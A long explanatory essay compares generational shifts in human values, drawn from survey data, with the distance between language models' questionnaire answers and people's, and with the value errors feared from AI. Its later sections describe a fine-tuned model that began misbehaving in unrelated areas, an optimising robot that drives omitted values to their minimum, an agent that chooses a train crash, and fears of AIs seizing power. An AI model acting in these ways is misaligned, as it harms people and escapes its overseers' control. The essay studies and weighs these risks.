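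Such evidence can't show that gender roles have stayed the same. As a made-up example, suppose that approval of working wives rises from 20% to 70% in a society with a history of ploughing, and from 40% to 85% in one without. Approval has risen by about 1.3 standard deviations in both, while the gap between them has only narrowed from 0.6 to 0.5. An old difference between societies can therefore persist even when attitudes in both shift by twice that difference. Similarities between neighbouring societies also weaken this evidence, as they do the evidence on slavery's legacy in the American South.

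### Stable values, or vaguer questions?

People can change their opinions on an issue, as they did on same-sex marriage, while keeping the same broad priorities. This can happen when they revise their factual beliefs or apply old values to new groups. People in different countries largely agree on what a value means, but they think of different behaviours when asked for examples of it.

However, a wider circle of concern can involve a change in basic values as well as a new application of old ones. In the ten-value scheme, benevolence covers people one is close to, and universalism covers everyone else. Schwartz and Bardi argue that universalism matters mostly when people have to deal with outsiders, and that it can threaten solidarity during a conflict. If people care more about strangers than their grandparents did, they give universalism more weight, which is a change in a basic value.

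Values may also appear stable because the questions about them are vaguer. Nearly everyone can endorse "honesty" or "helpfulness", because each person decides what the word requires. Short questionnaires also make groups look more alike, because random error in the answers widens the spread within each group. If half the variance in answers to a single question were random error, a true gap of 0.57 standard deviations would appear as 0.4. Hanel and colleagues used data that measured each basic value with one question but sexual morality with seven. This difference can explain part of the contrast between values and moral attitudes, but not a gap as large as the one between Pakistan and Sweden.

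How much answers change doesn't depend only on how general the question is. Even on the single question about stimulation, the oldest and youngest groups differed by 0.9 standard deviations. Some broad priorities, including obedience in children and the importance of religion, have also changed a lot over time. Meanwhile, American opinion on abortion and gun permits hardly moved, although those questions are specific.

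A better test would ask the same population both general and specific questions for several decades, using equally reliable scales for both. No such series goes back to 1958, when 94% of Americans disapproved of marriage between Black and white people. Americans then may well have ranked benevolence first and power last, as most populations do now. If so, that ranking is a poor guide to how a society will treat a particular group.

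## When have generational trends stalled or reversed?

Most of the large changes in American attitudes ran in one direction for decades. A few have since stalled or reversed, and commentators often announce others based on a single poll. A claimed reversal should be larger than sampling error and appear in surveys that use other methods and samples. To count as generational, it should also appear when today's young people are compared with young people in earlier surveys, because a drop in every age group at once may only reflect a temporary change in opinion.

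### Same-sex marriage since 2022

American support for same-sex marriage has slipped after rising for a quarter of a century. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts it at 65% in May 2026, down from 71% in 2022 and 2023. That is a fall of 0.17 standard deviations on the bell-curve assumption, or about a seventh of the rise since 1996. The share who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 62%. Most of that drop came between 2022 and 2023, which is too fast for cohort replacement to explain.

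The fall in support for same-sex marriage that Gallup measured only just passes the first test. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of 4 points. The difference between two such polls has a margin of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, and support fell by 6. The evidence for a fall is stronger than this comparison suggests, because Gallup found 71% support twice and then a lower figure in each of the next three years.

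PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026), which is based on a much larger survey, also found 65% support, down from 69% in 2022. The survey's 22,111 adults answered online in 2025, and its margin of error was below 1 point.

Polls by The Economist and YouGov give much lower figures. In July 2026, only 54% of their respondents said same-sex marriage should be legal, according to Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US*. But 32% were opposed, the same share as in Gallup's poll. The main difference is that 13% of YouGov's respondents said they were not sure. Comparing this poll with Gallup's 2022 figure would show a 17-point drop, most of it due to the different methods.

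Gallup traces most of the fall to Republicans, whose support dropped from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37%. That is still above the 22% recorded in 2004, the first year of the series by party (Lotz, 2026, *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks*). PRRI found 49% support among Republicans in 2025, when Gallup found 41%. A Gallup poll includes only about 300 Republicans, so chance may explain part of this gap. The party's figure can also fall without anyone changing their mind, if supporters of same-sex marriage stop calling themselves Republicans.

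For the third test, PRRI gives support by age:

| Age | 2015 | 2025 | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 71% | 67% | −0.1 |
| 30–49 | 56% | 68% | +0.3 |
| 50–64 | 48% | 63% | +0.4 |
| 65 and over | 41% | 61% | +0.5 |

Most people who were in their twenties in 2015 had moved into the second row's age group by 2025, so the first row compares two cohorts at the same age, and the later one is slightly less supportive. The decline came from young independents, whose support fell from 75% to 64%, while young Democrats became more supportive and young Republicans stayed level. PRRI did its 2015 interviews by telephone, and the switch to the web may have moved answers by a few points, but it would not easily explain why support fell in one age group and rose in the others.

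The gap between the youngest and oldest groups shrank from 30 points in 2015 to 6 in 2025, which matters more for the future. New adults replace about a sixth of the American adult population every ten years. With a 30-point gap, that would add about 5 points of support per decade. With a 6-point gap it would add only 1, so support can now rise quickly only if people change their minds.

Young people have moved further on laws that protect gay and transgender people from discrimination. Between 2015 and 2025, support for such laws among people under 30 fell from 80% to 70%, a drop of 0.3 standard deviations. Among Republicans under 30 it fell from 74% to 50%. Support among people aged 65 and over rose from 61% to 74%.

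*Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, a working paper by Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), also found that the young moved fastest. It analysed answers from 2.5 million Americans who visited a website offering tests of implicit attitudes between 2021 and 2024. Visitors who took the test on sexuality also rated their own preference on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer gay people) to +3 (strongly prefer straight people). The average among young visitors went from −0.17, a slight preference for gay people, to −0.01, almost no preference. Among older visitors it went from 0.24 to 0.27.

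The working paper describes a 10% increase in stated anti-gay bias overall, but the baseline was very small, so the average rose by only about 0.01 on a seven-point scale. Even among the young, the shift was only about 0.13 standard deviations. The visitors were volunteers. Charlesworth and her colleagues weighted them by age, politics and other characteristics, but weighting can't correct for a change in the kind of person who chooses to take such a test.

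Cox, Grace and Shields (2026), in *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?*, argue that they have not. They cite a report that men born in the 2000s hardly differ from men born in the 1980s on same-sex marriage. They also note that the share of Americans who think the country must do more to give gay people equal rights fell from half in 2020 to 39% in 2025. That drop could reflect hostility or a belief that the country has now done enough. The age figures support the modest conclusion that new cohorts are no longer more supportive than the ones before them and may be slightly less so.

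### The 1990s stall and today's young men

Attitudes to gender roles stalled earlier, in the mid-1990s. In *The End of the Gender Revolution?* (2011), the sociologists David Cotter, Joan Hermsen and Reeve Vanneman tracked Americans' answers to four General Social Survey questions on working mothers, male breadwinners and women in politics. The answers became steadily more egalitarian until the mid-1990s, then changed little up to 2008. Cohort replacement explained about half of the earlier rise but could not account for the stall. The researchers suggest that the stall came from the spread of a new outlook, in which women have a right to any career but mothers are still naturally suited to caring for children. They reached this explanation largely by ruling out others, so it is less certain than the stall itself.

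The stall didn't last. In *No, young men are not turning away from gender equality*, Reeves and Downey (2024) plot answers to the same four questions for later years and find support for equality rising among younger and older men and women. Men under 30 make up only about a tenth of each GSS sample, so a small reversal among them could go unnoticed, but a large one should be visible.

Surveys of other countries seem to contradict this. In 2026 the research firm Ipsos and King's College London asked people in 29 countries whether a wife should always obey her husband. The figures come from King's College London's *Almost a third of Gen Z men agree a wife should obey* (2026) and Newser's *1 in 3 Gen Z Men Say Wives Should Always Obey Husbands* (2026):

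| Generation | Men who agree | Women who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Generation Z (born 1997–2012) | 31% | 18% |
| Millennials | 29% | 19% |
| Generation X | 21% | 13% |
| Baby boomers (born 1946–1964) | 13% | 6% |

Ipsos' *International Women's Day 2026* (2026) reports that Generation Z men are also the most likely to say that young men should try to be physically tough.

The pattern is the same for men and women, with Generation Z and the baby boomers about 0.6 standard deviations apart in both groups. Press coverage concentrated on the young men, but whatever causes the difference is not specific to them.

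One possible cause is the mix of countries. Suppose 40% of men of every age agree in one country and 10% of men of every age agree in another. If 70% of the Generation Z men but only 10% of the baby boomer men come from the first country, then 31% of the Generation Z men and 13% of the baby boomer men will agree overall, although age makes no difference in either country. The real mix is probably less lopsided, but countries with traditional views of marriage do tend to have younger populations. The table also comes from a single year, so it can't show a trend.

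King's College London's *Gen Z men and women most divided on gender equality* (2025) reports that, across 30 countries, men and women in Generation Z disagreed more than those in any older generation on key questions about feminism, gender roles and women's rights. In the table above, the gap between men and women is 13 points in Generation Z and 7 points among baby boomers, but both gaps are about 0.4 standard deviations.

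Questions about feminism are especially hard to interpret. In a poll by the Survey Center on American Life (2023), 43% of Generation Z men called themselves feminists, compared with 61% of Generation Z women and most millennial men. But Reeves and Downey describe a YouGov poll in which 32% of Americans said yes when asked simply whether they were feminists, while 77% said yes when asked whether men and women should have equal rights and status and be treated equally in every way. A young man who rejects the label may be rejecting what he thinks feminists want now rather than equality. The Argument's *The bros are more liberal than you think* similarly distinguishes traditional gender norms, which are popular, from open misogyny, which few men share.

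Reeves and Downey found one decline, in young men's support for special efforts to hire and promote women. It has fallen somewhat, while young women's support has risen. This may be a real reversal, but it concerns a remedy for past discrimination and doesn't show that young men want women to have fewer rights.

### Are young people turning away from democracy?

In *The Danger of Deconsolidation* (2016), the political scientists Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk argued that citizens of rich democracies, especially the young, were losing their attachment to democracy. Their most quoted evidence came from the World Values Survey (WVS), in which people rate from 1 to 10 how essential it is to them to live in a democracy. About 72% of Americans born before the Second World War chose 10, but only about 30% of those born since 1980 did. This comparison can't separate the effects of age from those of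 cohort, and it counts an answer of 9 the same as an answer of 1.

Foa and Mounk's better evidence came from people of the same age surveyed in different years. In 1995, 16% of Americans in their late teens or early twenties called democracy a bad way to run the country. In 2011, 24% of that age group did, a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations. But national samples contain few people that young. If each survey had 200, the margin of error for the difference would be about 8 points, as large as the change.

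Welzel and colleagues reply that support for democracy has not declined worldwide, either over time or between generations. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support in 43 countries was 0.77 in 1995–98 and 0.79 in 2017–20. It rose in 27 countries and fell in 16, never by more than 0.15. In nine established democracies, younger cohorts were no less likely than older ones to both favour democracy and reject rule by a strong leader who need not bother with elections, in the 1990s or later.

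This is strong evidence against a general decline, though an average over nine countries could hide a fall in one of them. It is weaker evidence that democracy is safe. Welzel and colleagues also show that some people take democracy to mean obeying rulers. They divided each country's support for democracy into the part predicted by its emancipative values and the remainder. Only the predicted part was associated with having a more democratic government. So even if a steady share of people say they favour democracy, we can infer little about whether they would defend free elections.

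### Germans who went to school under the Nazis

The clearest case of a reversal within one cohort is among Germans who grew up under the Nazis, whose government set out to produce it. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare, by year of birth, how about 5,300 Germans answered questions about Jews, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. People who grew up under the Nazis were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to be committed antisemites, meaning that they gave extreme answers to a whole set of questions. People born in the 1920s and 1930s also had a more negative view of Jews on average.

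Germans who grew up under the Nazis were more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. A steady effect of age can't produce such a peak. Post-war Germans may have learned to hide antisemitic views, which would exaggerate the gap between them and the Nazi-era cohort. Concealment is a less plausible explanation for the gap between that cohort and older Germans, who had lived under the Nazis as adults.

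Voigtländer and Voth also found that the increase was largest in districts where many people had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914, so indoctrination worked best where it could build on existing prejudice. The study can't fully separate the effects of school from those of the Hitler Youth, the wartime press or other experiences of those years.

If 4% of all respondents were committed antisemites, two to three times that share would be 8% to 12%, which puts the cohort about 0.35 to 0.6 standard deviations above the average. The Nazis governed for only twelve years, but the difference was still measurable about sixty years after their defeat. A state with full control of schools and the press can evidently move a cohort's values within years, even if most of its members don't become extremists.

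### Are reversals usually small and brief?

Most reversals in American surveys have been modest. Charlesworth and colleagues note that bias on race, skin tone, disability and weight rose for about a year around 2016 and then resumed its decline. The stall in gender attitudes lasted a little over a decade. Disapproval of same-sex relations rose in the 1970s and 1980s, but its later fall was far larger. The fall in support for same-sex marriage and the levelling off of religious decline are too recent to classify.

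Larger reversals appear outside the polls. White Southerners' public defence of slavery hardened for about thirty years before the Civil War, and homicide in Western Europe rose for about thirty years after 1960.

The GSS can also miss reversals because it drops questions whose trends have reached a ceiling. According to Reeves and Downey, it stopped asking three questions on gender roles after 1998 and one about voting for a woman president in 2010, so it can't show whether Americans' answers to those questions have since reversed.

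Polling also goes back only about ninety years, to Gallup's early polls. If a large reversal happened in a given country once a century on average, there would still be a 41% chance of seeing none in that time. The longest series come from stable democracies, where people could answer freely. No comparable polls followed Germans through the 1930s, and Voigtländer and Voth could detect the change in that generation only because enough of its members were still alive in 1996. The survey record is therefore good evidence that reversals in stable democracies tend to be small, but we can learn little from it about how far values can turn back under other conditions.

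## How far do AI models' stated values lie from those of people?

Language models, the AI systems that reply to text with text, can answer the same questionnaires as people. Researchers have given them the World Values Survey (WVS) and the European Social Survey, so they can compare a model's answers with those of a country's population on the same scale.

### Putting a survey to a machine

Researchers leave out questions that make little sense for a program, such as those about health or income, then send the model each remaining question with its answer options. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so replies vary between runs and one reply per question is a poor measure. Libovický (2026) found in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* that a model's distance from the average American settled only after about 100 runs.

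The distance also depends on what researchers compare. Suppose 20% of people answer 0 on a question, 60% answer 0.5 and 20% answer 1. A model that always answers 0.5 is at zero distance from the average answer. If researchers compare the spread of answers, the distance is 0.2, because 40% of people's answers would have to move by half the scale to match the model's. The model's average distance from an individual is also 0.2. If researchers instead ask the model to state the percentages and it gets them right, the distance between the spreads is zero.

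### Predictions of people and the models' own answers

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked eight models for percentages and compared them with the answers of WVS respondents in 66 countries and regions on 144 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 came closest, at an average distance of 0.14 of the scale. But the prompt told the models to answer "based on your understanding of how humans may respond", so the figure shows how well GPT-5 predicts people's answers, not the distance between its own answers and theirs.

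The predictions fitted some countries much better than others. Those of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, were 0.10 from people's answers in the United States, 0.18 in China and 0.21 in Egypt. For most countries, the average of all countries' answers was more accurate than the model's predictions.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared models' own answers with their predictions of people's answers. The researchers put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B) and compared the replies with those of respondents in 13 combinations of country and language. When they asked the questions directly in English, the models' answers differed from people's by between 0.31 and 0.37 of the scale. When they asked GPT-5.4 how a person from the country would answer, the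 difference fell from 0.34 to 0.27. The other three models also came closer, though Claude only slightly. The models evidently hold information about people's values that their own answers don't reflect.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the European Social Survey instead. They argue that the WVS questions and results were probably in the models' training data, which would make the WVS a weaker test. They asked ten models 47 questions, 20 times each, and compared each model's most frequent answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The average distance from a respondent ranged from 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.42 for GPT-5.5 and one version of Mistral Medium 3.5. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better educated respondents, and of respondents in more Western countries.

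Part of the gap between models may have nothing to do with values. Twenty-one of the questions are Schwartz's short descriptions of people, which respondents compare with themselves. A model could reply "not like me at all" because it is a program, and so score as far from most people even if it ranked kindness and freedom as they do. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to answer about a fifth of the time, and Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of the dropped questions concerned controversial topics or particular institutions, where models and people may differ more.

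Both studies compare a model's single answer with the answers of many people, and because those people differ, no model could reach a distance of zero. Suppose individuals' answers to a typical question have a standard deviation of 0.3 of the scale. A model that always gave the average answer would still be about 0.24 of the scale away from the typical person. On that assumption, and if a model were equally far off on every question, the distances found by Wedgwood and colleagues would put the models 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations from the average respondent. Wightman and colleagues use a slightly different formula, and their distances would put the models about 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations away. These figures are rough, but even the lowest is larger than the average difference between two countries in the WVS, which is 0.4 standard deviations.

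### Models, countries and generations on one scale

Libovický compares models and countries more directly, by applying the same formula to both. For each of 143 WVS questions, he scaled the answers from 0 to 1 and squared the difference between the two averages. The mean of these squares was 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the closest and furthest of the country pairs he reports.

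He didn't include generations, but the same calculation would work for them. Researchers would take, say, Americans born before 1950 and Americans born after 1990, and calculate:

mean squared difference = average over all questions of (average answer of the older group − average answer of the younger group)²

With 400 people in each group, chance would add only about 0.0005 to the result. The latest American WVS sample has 2,596 respondents, so the comparison is feasible. Comparing people of the same age in surveys several decades apart would be better still, because it would keep out effects of age.

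Until someone does this, earlier results allow a rough estimate. The oldest and youngest of ten age groups in the WVS differ by about 0.25 standard deviations on average. If one standard deviation is 0.3 of the scale, that is a gap of 0.075, or 0.006 when squared. The mean would be nearer 0.009 if the gaps vary a lot between questions, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. The table sets this beside Libovický's figures for models that wrote out their reasoning before answering:

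| Groups compared | Mean squared difference | Typical gap as a share of the scale | Rough gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest and youngest age groups (estimate) | 0.006–0.009 | 0.08–0.09 | 0.25–0.3 |
| United States and Britain | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Mistral and the United States | 0.022 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 and the United States | 0.059 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 and the United States | 0.062 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
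| Germany and Iran | 0.069 | 0.26 | 0.9 |
| EuroLLM and the United States | 0.125 | 0.35 | 1.2 |

On these figures, the models were further from Americans than the oldest people are from the youngest, and one was further from Americans than Iranians are from Germans. The estimate for age groups pools 60 countries, including many where young and old hardly differ, so the gap within the United States is probably larger. All four models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so today's leading models may behave differently.

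Averaging over many questions also obscures the issues on which generations differ most. Australians' acceptance of divorce rose by 0.29 of the scale between their first and latest WVS surveys, a squared difference of 0.084. That is larger than the difference between Llama 3 and the United States on a typical question.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, report a much greater separation. They converted the answers of 106 models and about 95,000 WVS respondents to 242 questions into scores on Schwartz's ten basic values. Each person or model then becomes a point in a space with ten dimensions, and the distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the ten squared differences. The distances from the average human profile were:

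| | Distance |
|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B (the closest in the main table) | 0.41 |
| Average distance between humans, for comparison | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 |
| Ten open models, average | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 |

They give an average of 0.98 for the models they class as closed, although the twelve in their table average 0.95. Either figure would mean a gap of about 0.3 on each of the ten values if the gaps were equal. They compared models with countries using a second measure, which combines the gap between two averages with the difference in spread. The two most different countries were 0.48 apart on this measure, and most models were further than that from even the closest country.

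There are good reasons to doubt the size of this gap. The researchers let five language models decide which questions belong to which value. All five assigned the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although Schwartz's scheme defines benevolence as concern for people one is close to. Power also comes second among people worldwide in the researchers' scores, but last nearly everywhere in questionnaires designed to measure the ten values. The printed formula for scoring models is a sum with plus and minus signs, while the one for people is a plain average, so it isn't clear that the researchers scored both alike. The models also answered in 625 invented situations involving pressures such as poverty or rank, while the human respondents answered without these situations. The models' answers probably differ from people's, but these ten scores are weak evidence about which values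 account for the difference.

### Which decade's people do the models resemble?

Liu and colleagues also compared the models' predictions with three rounds of the WVS, conducted between 2005 and 2022, on 75 questions that appeared in all three. The predictions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 fitted the latest round best. They suggest this is because the people who rate models' answers during training hold current views, and because the internet contains more recent text than old text.

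Their choice of countries made this result more likely. For each model, they kept only the countries where it predicted answers in the latest round about as well as the worldwide average did. This left six countries and regions for GPT-5 and seven for DeepSeek-R1. The models did worse than that in most countries, so this rule favoured places where the latest round happened to fit. A fairer test would choose the countries without looking at the fit. The three rounds also cover less than twenty years, so they can't show whether a model is closer to today's 20-year-olds or to their grandparents at the same age.

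### Answers that shift with the prompt

A person's survey answers vary with the wording of a question, but a model's answers can change far more even when the questions stay the same. Libovický found a mean squared difference of 0.022 between Mistral and Americans when the model reasoned first and chose its words partly at random. When he made it always choose the most likely next word, the difference rose to 0.188. The model went from resembling a Western country to being much further from Americans than Iranians are from Germans.

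Context has similar effects. When Wedgwood and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which country the user came from, its answers moved by an average of 0.17 of the scale but ended up only 0.007 closer to those of people in that country. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a single prompt designed to make Qwen2.5-7B give more weight to power moved its score from 0.44 to 0.85, a larger change than Australia's on divorce.

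Liu and colleagues report more stable results. When they shuffled the answer options, each model's scores for the different countries correlated at 0.97 or more with its original scores. However, a correlation would not reveal a shift that moved the model equally far from every country.

It is therefore hard to say which answers count as the model's own. Asking plain questions without context is a reasonable convention for comparing models. But people rarely use models that way, so the distance measured with such questions may be a poor guide to the answers that users receive.

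### Right averages, wrong connections

People's opinions on different questions tend to be correlated. For instance, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model's answers could match the national average on both questions without showing the same correlation, and the usual measures would not detect this because they treat each question separately.

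Libovický treated each run of a model as one respondent. He calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across runs, did the same across people, and combined the differences into one number. Pairs of countries differed by 0.64 to 0.95 on this measure, while models and people differed by about 1.1 to 2.1. Mistral's average answers came closest to those of Americans, but its pattern of correlations differed from theirs by 1.62. Its answers were also more strongly correlated with each other than people's were, especially on social and political questions.

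If a model's average answers match people's but the correlations between its answers don't, agreement on the questions asked is a poor guide to agreement on new ones. For example, if a country became more religious, a model that overstates the link between religion and views on family life would predict large changes in those views, even if they hardly changed among people.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models. Each run was a single conversation, so a model could see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. Repeated runs of one model may also resemble one person interviewed many times more than they resemble a population, and the correlations would then mean something different from those across people. But this second objection would also weaken the reassuring results, because comparing a model's spread of answers with a population's also depends on treating repeated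 runs as a population.

### What models answer and what they do

People's survey answers don't always match their actions either. Americans overwhelmingly told pollsters that they accepted interracial marriage while employers kept calling Black applicants back less often. But a person's answers are usually related to how they vote, marry and work. Libovický points out that nobody can assume this for language models. A model may endorse a value when asked directly and still produce text on other subjects that reflects different values. He knows of no established method for checking whether the two match.

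The forecasting results make the problem worse, because a model that can predict people's answers can also reproduce them, even if something else shapes its behaviour when it writes code or runs a business. This resembles social desirability bias, but a person who hides an unpopular view usually formed it in the same society as the interviewer, and a model lacks that shared background.

In work published in 2026 and cited by Zhang and colleagues, Jan Betley and others trained a model further on one narrow task, and it began to behave in ways its makers did not want in entirely unrelated areas. The study did not directly compare survey answers with conduct, but it does show that researchers can't use a questionnaire a model completed before further training to infer how it will behave afterwards, even if the training has no obvious connection with the questions.

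Similarity between a model's questionnaire answers and people's is weak evidence that an AI value error would be small. A large gap is also hard to interpret, because the model may have been following an instruction, refusing to answer, or taking literally a question about how much it is like someone. To measure the difference that matters most, researchers would have to give people and models the same decisions, with real consequences, and compare what they do.

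## Is human value change large or small beside the errors feared from AI?

In 2023 the economist Robin Hanson argued that our descendants would be "unaligned" with us even if nobody built AI. If he is right, people who fear AI systems with strange values should fear their own great-grandchildren for the same reason. His argument has three premises:

- Humans are culturally plastic, so they can come to hold very different values.
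- Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed greatly, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
- That pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

Hanson concludes that people with very different values will soon exist, perhaps soon enough to conflict with people alive today. The best-known AI fear is that a single system rapidly improves itself, acquires new values and kills everyone. He thinks this resembles what he already expects, but with faster change, machine minds, and one system in charge instead of a whole society that might respect older people's property.

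### How plastic have people been?

People's values have changed a great deal on single issues. American approval of interracial marriage rose by about 3.3 standard deviations in 63 years, and twelve years of Nazi rule changed a generation's values in ways that were still detectable in surveys sixty years later.

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases two debates in which Hanson defends the premise. In one, with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Hanson lists changes that would dismay people from the ancient world: people no longer worship the old gods, they talk back to authority, and they put romance before devotion to family. Surveys have recorded recent changes of this kind in religion, obedience and sexual norms.

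The evidence that values can change without limit is much weaker. Populations almost everywhere rank benevolence at or near the top and power last. In the other debate, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that people's practical aims change a lot while core ones, such as wanting to be happy, stay the same. Hanson replies that the ancients cared little about happiness, and that people can't tell which of their own goals are fundamental. His claim about the ancients is hard to check because nobody surveyed them. The agreement among living populations favours Grace's view, but it can't show how values would change under conditions that no society has yet experienced.

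### Does value change keep pace with the economy?

Over very long periods, values probably follow technological and economic change, at least roughly. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, guesses in an online discussion that without such change, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. He adds that the change in values that came with farming was to a significant degree a result of the new way of life, and that a new preference for slavery or hierarchy did not lead people to farm.

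In the survey era, the link between economic growth and value change is looser. *Cultures and Persons* describes a test by Christian Welzel across 49 countries, in which rising wealth predicted rising emancipative values and vice versa. He had to extrapolate data for some of the missing years. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* contrasts Inglehart's view that values follow prosperity with a theory that economies can't develop until values have changed. If that theory is right, faster growth need not bring faster value change.

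China fits Hanson's premise poorly. Its economy grew several times over between the first and latest surveys there, but its score for emancipative values fell slightly.

In *World Value Drift*, Hanson discusses Jackson and Medvedev's finding that emancipative values rose in the West but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. He calls this "mildly good news" for anyone worried about drift, because the rest of the world isn't following the West. He thinks the difference may not last, since elites everywhere are probably closer to the Western trend and other people tend to follow elites, but he gives no figures to support this.

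The finding also counts against his own argument, because several Asian economies grew faster than Western ones without a matching change in these values. But *Worldwide divergence of values*, the study he discusses, warns that its results cover only 40 questions and might differ on others, so Asian cultures may have changed in ways it didn't measure.

### What would a fiftyfold acceleration mean?

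Hanson bases his forecast partly on earlier accelerations. According to Lantz, he says that about 20,000 years ago the economy doubled every 250,000 years, that a few centuries ago it doubled every 1,000 years, and that it now doubles about every 15 years. The first acceleration was therefore about 250-fold and the second about 67-fold. Another 50-fold acceleration would make the economy double about every four months. Two earlier accelerations are weak evidence for the size or date of a third, and surveys of values can't test the forecast.

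Welzel's index rises by about 0.002 a year in countries with repeated surveys. If it rose fifty times as fast, the Western average would go from 0.60 to 1, the top of the scale, in four years. Any further change in values would then have to be on other questions or back down the scale.

Younger cohorts replacing older ones couldn't produce such speed either, since only about a sixth of American adults are replaced in ten years. Adults would have to keep changing their minds far faster than surveys have ever recorded. Even when approval of interracial marriage rose suddenly between 1994 and 1997, it rose only three or four times as fast as the long-run average.

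Fiftyfold change is easier to imagine if most minds are digital, as in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes a society of emulated human brains. But then the comparison is no longer between AI and ordinary generations.

Hanson said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that values now change much faster than they used to, but he doesn't think calendar speed is what matters. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he asks why anyone should care about clock time rather than how much the minds involved experience.

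The oldest and youngest age groups in the World Values Survey (WVS) differ by about 0.25 standard deviations on average. If they were born 55 years apart, the economy would double nearly four times in that interval at Hanson's current rate. Ten doublings would then shift answers to a typical question by about 0.7 standard deviations, if every trend kept its direction. Some attitudes would move much further, but on this rough estimate the typical value would change by less than the present gap between Germany and Iran.

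### One missing value

The main opposing view concerns the kind of difference more than its size. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky says he would welcome a future full of beings whose pleasures and aims he couldn't understand. He fears a mind that has almost all human values but lacks one of them, and gives three examples:

- Without boredom, it might repeat a single best experience forever.
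- If it didn't care whether feelings were about anything real, it might enjoy the feeling of helping a friend without helping anyone.
- If it didn't value experience, it might go on making discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.)

He doesn't claim that every missing value would be this costly, only that more than one would.

Most changes in the survey record differ in kind from the errors feared from AI. People came to give obedience or religion less weight, but few populations dropped either altogether.

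*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically how leaving something out of an AI's goal can do harm. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. All the features compete for limited resources, so the robot can raise its score as long as it can take anything from a feature outside its goal. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature therefore ends up at its lowest possible level.

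How much this hurts depends on how low that level is and on whether gains elsewhere can compensate. Write U(s) for the person's utility in state s. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete goal is certain to push utility below any level you choose, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough, if and only if this condition holds:

for every u, the feasible states with U(s) ≥ u form a closed and bounded set

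In plain terms, no feature can rise or fall without limit while the person stays at least as well off as u.

A mind can also be dangerous without lacking any value. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine an agent that rates possible states of the world from 0 to 1 and agrees with humans on nearly all of them. In their example, a railway junction has four possible settings. The agent rates three of them as humans do but gives 1.0 to the one that makes two trains crash, so with enough power it will choose that setting.

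If humans consider no state perfect, an agent can bring about the worst outcome by misjudging just one state. If they consider some states perfect, there is more room for error. Suppose humans consider 200 of 1,000 states perfect and use at least three different ratings. To be certain to bring about the worst outcome, an agent would have to misjudge at least 201 states, because it would have to rate every perfect state too low and one of the worst states too high.

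These results prove that values can be nearly the same as human values and still be disastrous, but they don't show how often training would produce such values. The mathematics doesn't depend on the agent being a machine.

### Do humans face the same problem?

As Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's view in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill, seize power or create a worthless future. Hanson thinks AIs are no more likely than future humans to do these things, so he concludes that the extra fear is partiality towards one's own group.

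Carlsmith, a philosopher, thinks the middle step is weakly supported. Training an AI to do human jobs doesn't guarantee that it acquires human values, and laws that restrain people may not restrain AIs that hold most of the power. He also suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by modern values once they had thought about them. Aristotle might have given up his defence of slavery if someone had explained why it was wrong. In that case, his values were closer to ours than his opinions were. Surveys can't settle this, because they record people's answers and not what they would conclude after long reflection.

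Mowshowitz takes a similar view in his debate with Hanson. He says he would be mostly content with a galaxy-spanning civilisation with the values of China in 2000 BC.

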